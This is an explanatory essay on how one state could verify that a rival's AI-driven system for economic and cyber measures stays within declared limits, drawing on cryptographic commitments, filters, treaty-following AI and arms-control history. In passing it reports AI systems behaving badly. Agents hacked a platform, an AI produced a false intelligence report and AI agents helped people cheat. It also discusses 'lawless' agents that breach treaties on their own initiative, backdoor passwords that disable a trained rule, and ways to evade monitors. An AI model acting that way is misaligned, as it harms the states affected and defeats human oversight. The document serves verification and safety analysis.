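# Verifying that a rival state's automated policy system keeps within its declared limits

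## What an automated policy system is and why a rival would want it checked

An automated policy system is software, usually built on an AI model, that selects or carries out measures on behalf of a government. These may be economic measures, such as customs holds or asset freezes, or cyber operations. A government that uses such a system will normally set limits on it. A constitutional limit is a standing rule that neither the system nor the people who run it may override in ordinary operation. "Constitutional" here refers to the rank of the rule, not to a country's written constitution.

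A declared threshold is a constitutional limit that one government has stated to another as a measurable boundary. For example, "Our system takes at most 20 automatic measures in 24 hours" is a declared threshold, because a person with the right records could count the measures and see whether there were more than 20. "Our system acts responsibly" does not qualify because it gives no measurable boundary.

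The host is the state whose system is being checked, and the counterpart is the rival that wants assurance that the system stays within its declared limits. The host keeps the model, its data and its operating records secret because a counterpart that knew them could learn how to evade or trick the system. No two rival states have an arrangement for checking limits of this kind, but there is long experience of inspection in arms control, laboratory work on checking secret software, and a recently begun diplomatic exchange on AI between the United States and China.

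### Real systems so far

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Its job is to analyse proposals and give technical advice, but ministers make the decisions.

In September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented "Diella", until then a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister in charge of public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders, as a remedy for corruption. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting Diella up and running it, so a human politician answers for what it does. Even if Diella awarded every contract alone, it would be acting on companies that bid for Albanian public money, which is very different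 from acting against another state.

Military command is closer to the subject. War on the Rocks, an American journal of defence and strategy, lists decision support and targeting recommendations among the military uses of AI. The Maven Smart System of the US armed forces, for example, combines images and other sensor data and proposes targets, and an officer decides whether to strike. This approval may be a weaker check in practice than on paper, because an officer who gives it in seconds, without looking at the evidence, is in effect leaving the decision to the software. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions must stay in human hands.

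None of these systems takes measures against a foreign government without a person's approval. To see what checking would involve, one has to imagine a system that does.

### The worked example

State A runs a system that makes 10,000 decisions a year on economic and cyber measures against State B. State A grades the measures from 1 to 5. Level 1 might be an extra customs inspection of one shipment, level 3 a freeze on one company's assets, and level 5 a cyber operation that shuts down a payment network. State A has declared four limits to State B:

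1. The system takes no measure above level 3 without a named official's prior approval.
2. It takes at most 20 automatic measures in 24 hours.
3. It never acts against hospitals or nuclear command.
4. State A does not change the system without 30 days' notice.

Here, a decision is any choice the system makes, including doing nothing. A measure is an action that takes effect against State B, and an automatic measure is one that no person approved beforehand.

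The system makes ten thousand decisions a year, or about 27 a day. The second limit allows at most 20 automatic measures a day, or 20 × 365 = 7,300 a year, so at least 2,700 decisions must end either in no action or in an action that an official approved first. If State A reported 9,000 automatic measures for the year, State B would know without an inspection that the system had broken the cap.

State B cares about the limits because a breach could harm it within minutes. For example, a faulty data feed could cause the system to misclassify ordinary bank transfers as preparations for war just as the cap on automatic measures fails. Within ten minutes, the system could freeze the accounts of 60 companies and break into the networks of two ports. State B's officials would see the frozen accounts and the intrusions but not the faulty feed, so this would look to them like the start of a deliberate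 attack, and they would have little time to choose a response. State A's leaders may not learn of the fault until State B retaliates.

Parts of this story have happened. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026, while US forces were operating against Iran, an AI system produced a false intelligence report that almost "started a war" with China. The same analysis cites research in which some large language models, the kind of AI that produces text, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. Software can also exceed its limits without a false report to trigger it. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 AI agents belonging to the company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the incident among the reasons that calls for independent evaluation have become more urgent.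 None of these cases involved a system like State A's, so they can't be used to estimate how often such a system would fail, but they do make the ten-minute scenario hard to dismiss.

State B can detect some breaches unaided, such as the system disabling a hospital. It can count the measures that affect it, but it cannot tell an automatic measure from one that an official approved. A quiet cyber intrusion may go unnoticed for months, and an unannounced change to the software may leave no trace in State B. The evidence of these less visible breaches is inside State A.

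### Verification and confidence-building

Verification means obtaining evidence that would expose a breach if there were one. If State A briefs officials from State B with slides on the cap of 20, the slides will be the same whether the system took 20 measures yesterday or 50. If State A instead lets inspectors count the entries in a complete record that nobody can alter unnoticed, they will find any measures over the cap.

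The briefing belongs to the other category, confidence-building, which is voluntary openness between rivals. Such openness reduces misunderstanding but would not expose a breach. War on the Rocks traces its history back to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' work to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the US election.

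Such arrangements are easy to leave. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. They also differ from an arms control treaty with inspections. Under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could go to a base, pick a deployed missile and check whether it carried the number of warheads the other side had declared, so a false declaration ran a real risk of discovery.

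A hotline would still be worth having in the worked example. During the ten-minute fault, State A's duty officer could ring State B and explain that the system had malfunctioned and that engineers were shutting it down. State B would have to decide whether to believe this, because a government that had launched the attack on purpose could make the same call. Only separate evidence about the system would help State B tell a fault from a deliberate attack.

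### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed only on confidence-building measures and general principles for AI. In the first text, from November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The text covers only that decision and provides no way to check how either side makes it.

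After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said that China and the United States would pursue a dialogue on AI, but little had come of it by mid-September, as Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, then told reporters that the dialogue now existed. The United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later President Trump received Xi in Washington.

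The two governments published separate accounts of that summit. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. In its account, the Chinese government affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control" and spoke of continuing the dialogue.

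InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House did not say when the incident channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. War on the Rocks observed that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any mechanism for verification or enforcement.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that the channel would not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. He said named contacts and an agreed way of classifying incidents could help early in a crisis, when the danger is miscalculation. But earlier lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

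The exchange due by November appears to have been Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Korea Times had read the September wording that way, and Bessent said before the trip that the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In a speech shortly before the meeting, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Testing practices are relevant to verification, but a state can describe how it tests its models without showing anyone the results.

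The leaders' meeting lasted about an hour, and AI was one subject among many. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

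Bessent went further the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions.

Even Bessent's account alone leaves the scope of the agreement uncertain. He referred to "any military decisions" and, in the same sentence and again later, to "major" military actions. He did not define "major" or say whether a person who is "involved" must approve the action or only know about it. State A's first limit in the worked example is much narrower and much easier to check, because it requires a named official's prior approval for anything above level 3 on a fixed scale.

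Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Whether checks are possible at all

David Sacks, a leading adviser to Trump on AI, told Fox News before the September summit that it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured any commitment on AI. He contrasted this with the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, the Associated Press reported. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, had similarly judged in its 2021 final report that limits on AI-enabled weapons were technically unverifiable.

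A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but an AI model is a file that a person can copy in minutes and run in an ordinary-looking building. War on the Rocks adds that AI is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and makes states reluctant to disclose what they have. The suspicion is mutual, and each side wants proof from the other first. Before the summit, an account with links to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only once the United States had shown that its safety rules bind its own companies.

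Other researchers, however, believe that useful checks could be ready within years if governments paid for their development. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research institute RAND argued in 2025 that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. They acknowledged that some of the necessary devices do not exist yet and that others have not been rigorously tested. The researchers have designs and prototypes, but no government has tried such a scheme on a rival.

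Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly a state has promised. Sacks was speaking during a debate on slowing down the most advanced AI. To check a promise to slow down, the United States would need to know what every large computing centre in China was doing. State A's limits concern one identified system and a stock of 10,000 decisions a year. To check whether that system took 21 automatic measures on a particular day, an inspector needs good records of it but does not need to know what State A's other computers were doing.

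The narrower promise answers much of Sacks's objection, but one serious problem remains. State A could keep the declared system within its limits and take the forbidden measures through a second, undeclared system or a human channel. State B would then have to search a whole country for something easy to hide, which is the problem Sacks describes. The RAND proposals are less useful here because they deal with AI that runs on thousands of high-end chips, and a policy system could run on far fewer.

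### Hash and commitment

Whichever view is right about the undeclared system, checking the declared one requires a way to hold State A to records that State B may not read. The basic tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and the smallest change to the file gives a different one. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the word "hello" gives a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody can run the calculation backwards from the code to the file, or knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code.

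A commitment is a hash that one party hands over now so that it can later show that a file is the original. Suppose State A computes a hash of its decision records every night and sends the 64 characters to State B. State B learns nothing about the decisions from them. Six months later, a dispute arises over the night of 3 March, and State A opens that night's file to an inspector, who computes the hash again. If it matches the hash State B received in March, the file is the one that existed then. If State A has deleted even one line, the hashes will differ.

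If the file's content is easy to guess, State B can work it out from the hash. For example, if the file contained only the number of automatic measures that day, State B could hash every number from 0 to 1,000 and find the one that matched the code it had received, all in less than a second. State A therefore adds a long random number to the file before computing the hash, and discloses that number only when it opens the file.

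A commitment makes later changes to a record detectable, but it doesn't show that the record was accurate in the first place. State A could leave a measure out of the file on 3 March, before computing the hash, and the codes would still match six months later. The nightly deadline makes this harder, because State A must choose its false version before it knows which nights State B will ask about or what State B has seen for itself.

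## Writing limits that another state can check

State B's ability to check a limit depends first on how the limit is worded. Even State A's seemingly exact cap of 20 automatic measures in 24 hours leaves gaps that State A could exploit without lying.

If "24 hours" means a calendar day, the system can take 20 measures at 11:50 p.m. and 20 more at 12:10 a.m., or 40 in twenty minutes. It is also unclear what counts as one measure. In the ten-minute fault, the system froze the accounts of 60 companies, and State A could count this as one measure if a single instruction to the banks named all 60. An official might also sign a blanket approval every January for everything the system will do that year. Read literally, the cap would then never apply, because no measure would be automatic.

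A tighter version would read, "In any 24-hour period, the system acts on at most 20 accounts, shipments or computer networks in State B without an official's separate prior approval for each." An inspector with complete records could apply this sentence without asking State A what it meant.

The other three limits have similar gaps. State A grades its own measures, so it could relabel a level 4 measure as level 3 and avoid approval, unless the agreement defines each level. "Hospital" may or may not include the company that supplies the hospital's electricity. "Changed" may refer only to the model, or also to its data feeds and written instructions, which an engineer can use to alter its behaviour without touching the model.

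Wording also affects how hard it is to build software that enforces a rule. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) compare a ban on all AI queries about cybersecurity with a ban on queries used for offensive cyber operations, and expect the first to be easier to enforce. Software can identify a query's subject from its text, but identifying its use requires working out what someone intends to do with the answer. However, the broader ban would also stop a hospital's technicians from asking how to repair a server.

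### Where a limit can sit

State A can implement a limit through a simple program outside the model, through the model's training, or through a legal duty on its officials. State B would have to examine something different in each case.

A blocking program stands between the model and the systems that carry out measures. It receives each proposed measure with its level, its target and any approval, and applies a few fixed tests. However the model arrived at a proposal, the program discards it if the system has already taken 20 automatic measures in the past 24 hours, if the level is above 3 and no approval is attached, or if the target is on the list of hospitals. A person can read a short program from beginning to end, which nobody can usefully do with the billions of numbers that make up a large AI model. Cryptographic methods may also let State A prove facts about the program without disclosing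 what passed through it. But the program is no help if measures can bypass it or if it receives false information, such as a cyber operation mislabelled as level 2.

Where fixed tests are too crude, a second AI model could judge compliance. Scher and Thiergart describe a design in which State B would write a filter and State A would run it on everything that enters or leaves the system. The filter could send State B only the words "permitted" or "not permitted". They estimate that such a filter would take one to two years to develop and add less than 10 per cent to the cost of running the model. The main difficulties are making sure that nothing bypasses the filter and letting someone examine the flagged cases without exposing State A's secrets.

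Scher and Thiergart think even a filter that misses most forbidden queries could be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many queries. If the filter catches one forbidden query in ten and a violation takes 50 queries, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a state that had found a blind spot would send every query through it. The filter would also be much less useful against State A's system, which could do grave harm with a single level 5 measure, because it would miss that measure nine times out of ten.

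Developers can build a limit into a model by training it until it tends to refuse forbidden measures. Such a limit can extend to cases that nobody listed. A blocking program with a list of 900 hospitals would let through an attack on a field hospital that opened last week, whereas a well-trained model might recognise the target as a hospital. But State B cannot find this tendency by inspecting the model, and State A has several ways to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart mention a secret password that makes the model drop the rule, and retraining that removes the rule altogether. Most research on preventing such retraining assumes an attacker with less than 1 per cent of the computing resources used in the original training, but a state might use more than 100 per cent if it could do so secretly.

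Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the tests then in use could not establish what a model was inclined to do. They suggested re-running parts of the training to confirm that it instilled the rule and added no obvious backdoor, which would require a great deal of access. They estimated that making this approach work would take between one year and 100 years, and put a question mark after the upper figure.

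*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, advises governments to base new rules on human obligations rather than technological fixes, so that the rules survive changes in technology. Legal duties, which fall on people, also settle who answers for a failure. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority. Lawyers disagree about whether software can count as an organ because, under the Commission's commentary, an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group".

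*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article about software that would obey treaties, argues that a state's AI systems can come under these rules without becoming legal persons, since the state instructs them and supplies the computing power they depend on. The two states could also settle the matter with a treaty clause saying that every act of the system is an act of State A. State A could then not escape responsibility for an attack on a hospital by blaming the software. But the clause would not help State B find out what happened. An official's signature on an approval, for example, is weak evidence that a human made the decision.

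For State B, limits that a computer can check by counting or looking something up, such as the cap and the approval rule, are best enforced by the blocking program. The program is also needed to enforce the hospital limit for listed sites. A trained disposition could cover the rest as an extra safeguard, but State B should not rely on it. State A's engineers must give the 30-day notice themselves, and State B can use a hash to check whether they did.

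### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* would give the trained disposition a much larger role. It proposes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that obey their government except where an instruction or action would violate a designated treaty. The idea extends "law-following AI", a proposal by O'Keefe and others for agents that are loyal to the people they serve but refuse to break the law.

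The article discusses agents that are loyal but lawless, which might break a treaty without orders because they calculate that their government would benefit. The other side could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, and might assume it had. Even a government that intended to keep its word would then struggle to make a believable promise. The article cites experiments in which people got AI agents to cheat for them without saying precisely what they wanted, and the AI agents went along with this far more often than human agents did.

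The proposed agent would test each goal or planned action before going ahead. Suppose State A's system plans a level 5 measure: shutting down a payment network through which a hospital in State B orders its drugs.

1. The agent looks for treaty problems in the plan and notices the ban on acting against hospitals.
2. It finds the clause and sets out the plausible readings. The ban may cover only measures aimed at a hospital, or any measure that foreseeably disrupts one.
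3. If the text leaves the question open, the agent consults whatever else the treaty allows, such as other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the measure is to be a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty accepts. Say the estimate is 30 per cent and the treaty accepts 1 per cent.
5. It refuses, and may suggest another course. With an estimate of half of one per cent, it would have gone ahead.

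The fourth step changes the limit from a ban to a maximum risk. State A declared that its system *never* acts against hospitals, but the agent allows a 1 per cent risk of doing so in each decision. If each of the year's 10,000 decisions carried the full 1 per cent risk, about 100 would be breaches. Most decisions would carry far less risk, but governments that agree on such a figure should realise that it permits some risk of attacking a hospital.

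Current models have some of the legal skill this would take. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, in which law students argue an invented international case. The entries received average to superior scores, although the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. Fully analysing every decision might take too many resources, so the article suggests that agents could use rules of thumb for routine cases and reuse earlier reasoning. It describes today's agents as too brittle for the scheme as a whole.

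The article claims that if the remaining problems can be solved, states would gain a "powerful, verifiable and self-executing commitment mechanism" that needs less intrusive inspection, because compliance would be part of the agent's design. The claim that it would be verifiable is doubtful. The article suggests that both governments could publish the treaty text and their agents' standing instructions, but concedes that each would still have to verify that the other's agents use these texts and continue to use them. State A could publish one agent and use another. State B would face the same problem with a blocking program, but with an agent it would also have to deal with a model that it cannot read and whose written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision. If Scher and Thiergart are right that confirming a trained-in rule means re-running parts of the training, inspections might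 become more intrusive.

Two honest agents could also interpret the same text differently. Government lawyers often defend the reading that suits their own side, and *Treaty-Following AI* expects states to want much the same from their agents. State A's agent might then allow a measure that State B's agent would refuse. Precise wording leaves less room for disagreement, since "at most 20" cannot be read as permitting 21.

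### The rules that AI companies publish

AI companies already train models to follow written rules of conduct, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In Anthropic's original method, an AI system used the constitution to give feedback on the answers of the model being trained. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that the sources for such principles have ranged from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to Apple's terms of service. Scale AI marketed its military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that included the laws of war.

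Like State A's declaration, these documents let an outsider read how a system is supposed to behave, but they are poor evidence of how it does behave. OpenAI had published its Model Spec well before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Applying a principle taken from a human rights declaration also takes judgement, so State B has nothing to count. A company constitution is not a constitutional limit in the sense that matters to State B, because the company that runs the system can set it aside by revising the text or training a special version of the model without it. It could still serve as a first draft for two governments that wanted a shared text.

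### Four questions for the evidence

Even if the limit is perfectly worded, State B needs evidence about more than the limit itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the RAND working paper that proposes six layers of checks, separates the uses of AI that a state declares from those it does not. A declaration can be false, or it can accurately describe something that the rules forbid. An undeclared use can run on computers that inspectors know about or on hidden ones.

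For a policy system, a possible false declaration leads to the question *which system is it?* If the software that inspectors test is not the software that acts against State B, good test results are worthless. An accurate declaration leads to *does it keep the limits?* Undeclared uses lead to *is it the only one?*, whether the second system runs in a known building or a secret one. Baker and colleagues assume that inspectors repeat their checks at intervals. State A could alter its software the day after they leave, so State B also has to ask: *will it stay the same?*

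A failure on any one of these questions is enough to hide a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the checks together are only about as strong as the weakest one. Suppose State B had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a substituted system, 80 per cent for a broken limit, 70 per cent for a secret change and 10 per cent for an undeclared system. State A would build the undeclared system and face a 10 per cent risk of detection, even though the average across the four routes is 62.5 per cent. Better tests of the declared system would not raise that risk. The rule of thumb is less reliable if State A spreads small violations over several routes.

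This division of the problem works for a small policy system too, although the RAND paper drew it up for much larger computing operations.

### Evidence for the four limits

The table applies the second and fourth questions to State A's declaration, assuming State B is already confident about which system it is looking at.

| Limit | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it | Secret that the evidence exposes |
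|---|---|---|---|
| No measure above level 3 without a named official's prior approval | A complete record in which every level 4 or 5 measure has an approval with an earlier time | One such measure with no approval, or with an approval that came after it | Which serious operations State A has run, who authorises them and how quickly |
| At most 20 automatic measures in 24 hours | A complete record with times, in which no 24-hour period contains more than 20 | Any 24-hour period that contains 21 | The pace of State A's operations, including those that State B has not noticed |
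| No action against hospitals or nuclear command | The blocking program's list of forbidden targets, and a complete record with no measure against them | A measure against such a site that State B can trace to the system | Which of State B's nuclear command sites State A has identified |
| No change without 30 days' notice | The same hash of the installed software at every check, except after a change that State A announced in time | A new hash with no notice, or with less than 30 days' notice | When State A repairs or improves the system, but not what it alters |

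A single entry can show that the system broke any of the first three limits, but confirming that it kept them requires a complete record. State B can partly test completeness by comparing the record with events it experienced. If State B was subject to a customs hold on 3 March and the record for that day omits it, the record is incomplete.

A state's claim to have kept the hospital limit is the hardest to refute fairly. As *Treaty-Following AI* observes about bans on cyberattacks, an attack on a protected network does not show that an AI agent did it, let alone which state's. The same limit also creates a secrecy problem. To block measures against nuclear command, State A must list the sites, and the list would tell State B which of its sites State A has found. If State B supplied the list instead, it would reveal to a rival where its nuclear command is.

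Requiring State A to give 30 days' notice before changing its system can make the system less safe. If State A's engineers discover a flaw that lets intruders in, they must either leave it unfixed for 30 days or break the rule. An exception for urgent repairs would solve this, but it would also cover any change that State A chose to call urgent.

### Rewriting a vague limit

If State A had promised only "a proportionate response under meaningful human control", no entry in a record could contradict it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where, as Boulanin and colleagues report, it competes with phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgement". In 2019 a UN group of government experts agreed that the human element was important, but that the type and degree of human involvement needed further clarification.

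Boulanin and colleagues make the idea more concrete by dividing control into three kinds of measure. The first limits how a weapon may be used: its targets and tasks, how long and where it operates, its effects, and how to shut it down. The second controls the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. The third lets a person supervise the weapon and intervene. With some adaptation, the same headings yield clauses for State A's system:

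1. The system takes only measures on an agreed list, which gives each one a level from 1 to 5.
2. When it responds to an act by State B, its measure does not exceed the level that the list gives to that act.
3. Every automatic measure ends after 72 hours unless a named official renews it.
4. The system takes no automatic measure in a computer network that also serves a hospital.
5. For each measure above level 3, a named official opens the evidence, waits at least ten minutes, and then approves or rejects that measure alone.
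6. A duty officer can stop all automatic measures within 60 seconds, and State A demonstrates this every month.

The first three clauses replace "proportionate", and the others replace "meaningful human control". An inspector could check all six against records or a demonstration, but State A could keep every one and still do to State B what the original promise was meant to prevent. Proportionality compares the harm of a response with the seriousness of what provoked it. Under the second clause, freezing the assets of a firm with ten employees counts the same as freezing those of a firm with 50,000. The system could also ruin an exporter by ordering an extra inspection of every shipment, because each inspection would count only as level 1. An official could open the evidence, leave it unread for the required ten minutes, and then approve the measure.

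Baker and colleagues see the same difficulty in rules for AI development, where a limit on computing power or a maximum test score may fail to prevent the harmful capabilities that worried governments. They recommend cautious thresholds, regularly reassessed, where an exact rule is impossible. *Treaty-Following AI* calls the problem "governance misspecification": a treaty that lists constraints without explaining their purpose can lead an AI agent to find ways around them. The article proposes writing the purpose into the treaty, since international law already directs readers to interpret a treaty in the light of its "object and purpose".

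Applying a statement of purpose requires the judgement that the six clauses removed, so whether State A passes an inspection should not depend on it. The statement would be more useful when the two governments revise the clauses. If a year's records showed that level 1 inspections had ruined a company, the governments could add a cap on measures against any one company.

Exact limits also let State B work out when State A's system will stop responding automatically. If State B provokes 20 automatic measures early one morning, the system can do nothing more without an official until the next morning. State A would need enough officials on duty to cover those hours, each with time to read the evidence.

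## Agreeing how much access inspectors get

The complete record that State B needs to check most of the limits would also expose State A's secrets. The two governments therefore have to agree how much inspectors may see, and they may fail to reach an agreement even if both want the limits to hold.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could save the money by agreeing on limits, yet they seldom do. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state could remove this fear by letting in enough inspectors. In their account, states refuse because the inspectors would see too much:

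1. A state may gain by secretly breaking a limit, so its rival needs a good enough chance of catching it. This sets a minimum amount of access, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.
2. Access also exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the limit, such as the weak points of a military base.
3. If the rival learns enough of these secrets, it will do better by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement. This sets a maximum amount of access, the security requirement.
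4. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no amount of access suits both governments, and they make no agreement.

The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out a small discount for later gains, Coe and Vaynman's formula says that an agreement can hold only if

(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that a secret breach succeeds in a given period, G is what the host would gain from success, and c is the cost of the attempt. S is the most the agreement can be worth to the host. The host loses S if the breach succeeds, because everyone then sees the result, or if inspectors detect the attempt first, which happens with probability d.

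Suppose that over a year p is 20 per cent, G is 100, c is 2 and S is 40. The breach is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 18 to State A, and the expected loss reaches 18 when d is about 31 per cent. If G were 150, State B would need a 62.5 per cent chance of detection. If State A could safely allow only enough access for a 20 per cent chance, the two states could not agree in either case. No government could reliably quantify its rival's temptation to cheat, but the formula shows that State B never needs to be certain of detecting a breach. It also implies that some agreement would always be possible if access revealed only whether State A was complying.

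Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction of UN weapons inspectors as a sign that it had something to hide. The palaces that inspectors wanted to search were also where Saddam Hussein lived, and the office that had concealed the weapons work also ran his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. State A might likewise refuse to open its records to State B even if it is keeping within its declared limits.

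The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how narrower access can make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections at home. In the second round of talks, its negotiators proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. They knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had been protecting bureaucratic incompetence more than military power.

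That change of mind suggests that the maximum depends partly on politics. Vaynman's later book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make an agreement between adversaries possible.

### Where a policy system fits

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rate 24 kinds of arms technology on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones, so inspectors have to examine them more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes inspections riskier for the host, because an inspector who comes to check one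 item will see many others.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is isolated. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, yet a visitor to the plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, and governments have accepted intrusive inspections there. Warships are widely used but easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They place five technologies there, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology, and find only one arms control agreement among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Five cases are few, and the researchers rated the technologies themselves,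 but the pattern fits the trade-off.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well, and State A's system seems to belong there. Software that picks shipments to search for smuggled goods could also pick them to punish State B, and the system draws on intelligence reports, bank connections and cyber tools that State A uses for many other purposes. An inspector looking for an undeclared system would face both difficulties in full.

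The declared system is easier to check, because an inspector can count its automatic measures without deciding whether the software is civilian or military. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing a dead-zone technology should manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. State A's cap, its approval rule and its ban on certain targets all restrict behaviour. The drawback is that a rival can respond only after a violation. State B could probably accept this if the violation were an extra customs inspection, but hardly if it were a level 5 attack on a payment network.

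### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered at most three visits a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should tolerate, and, as War on the Rocks observes, no technical expert had produced either.

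The number of inspections the United States wanted had already fallen. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that US officials first worked with 20 a year, enough to sample 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later treated eight to ten as sufficient to deter cheating, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. A US-British memorandum of 1 April 1963 paired seven inspections with seven automatic seismic stations (LBJ Presidential Library, 2025). Later that month, the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past) cited unnamed sources for a new offer of 30 inspections over seven years, or about four a year.

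On the original American figures, about 100 tremors a year would go unidentified. If five of them were secret tests, inspectors chose sites at random, and a visit to a test site always exposed the test, three inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of catching at least one test. Seven would have a 31 per cent chance, and 20 would have a 68 per cent chance. Seismologists could have improved these odds by picking out the tremors most likely to be tests. But Kennedy could not calculate whether a 31 per cent risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev, or whether the US Senate would accept it.

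Earlier in the talks, a US background paper had rejected an inspection quota "based on a purely political decision". The paper is held in a nuclear archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. By late 1962 the two sides were arguing about how many inspections the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned in a conversation with a Soviet deputy foreign minister. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a US State Department account, the two men met without an interpreter. Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets came away believing that he had offered two to four, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept.

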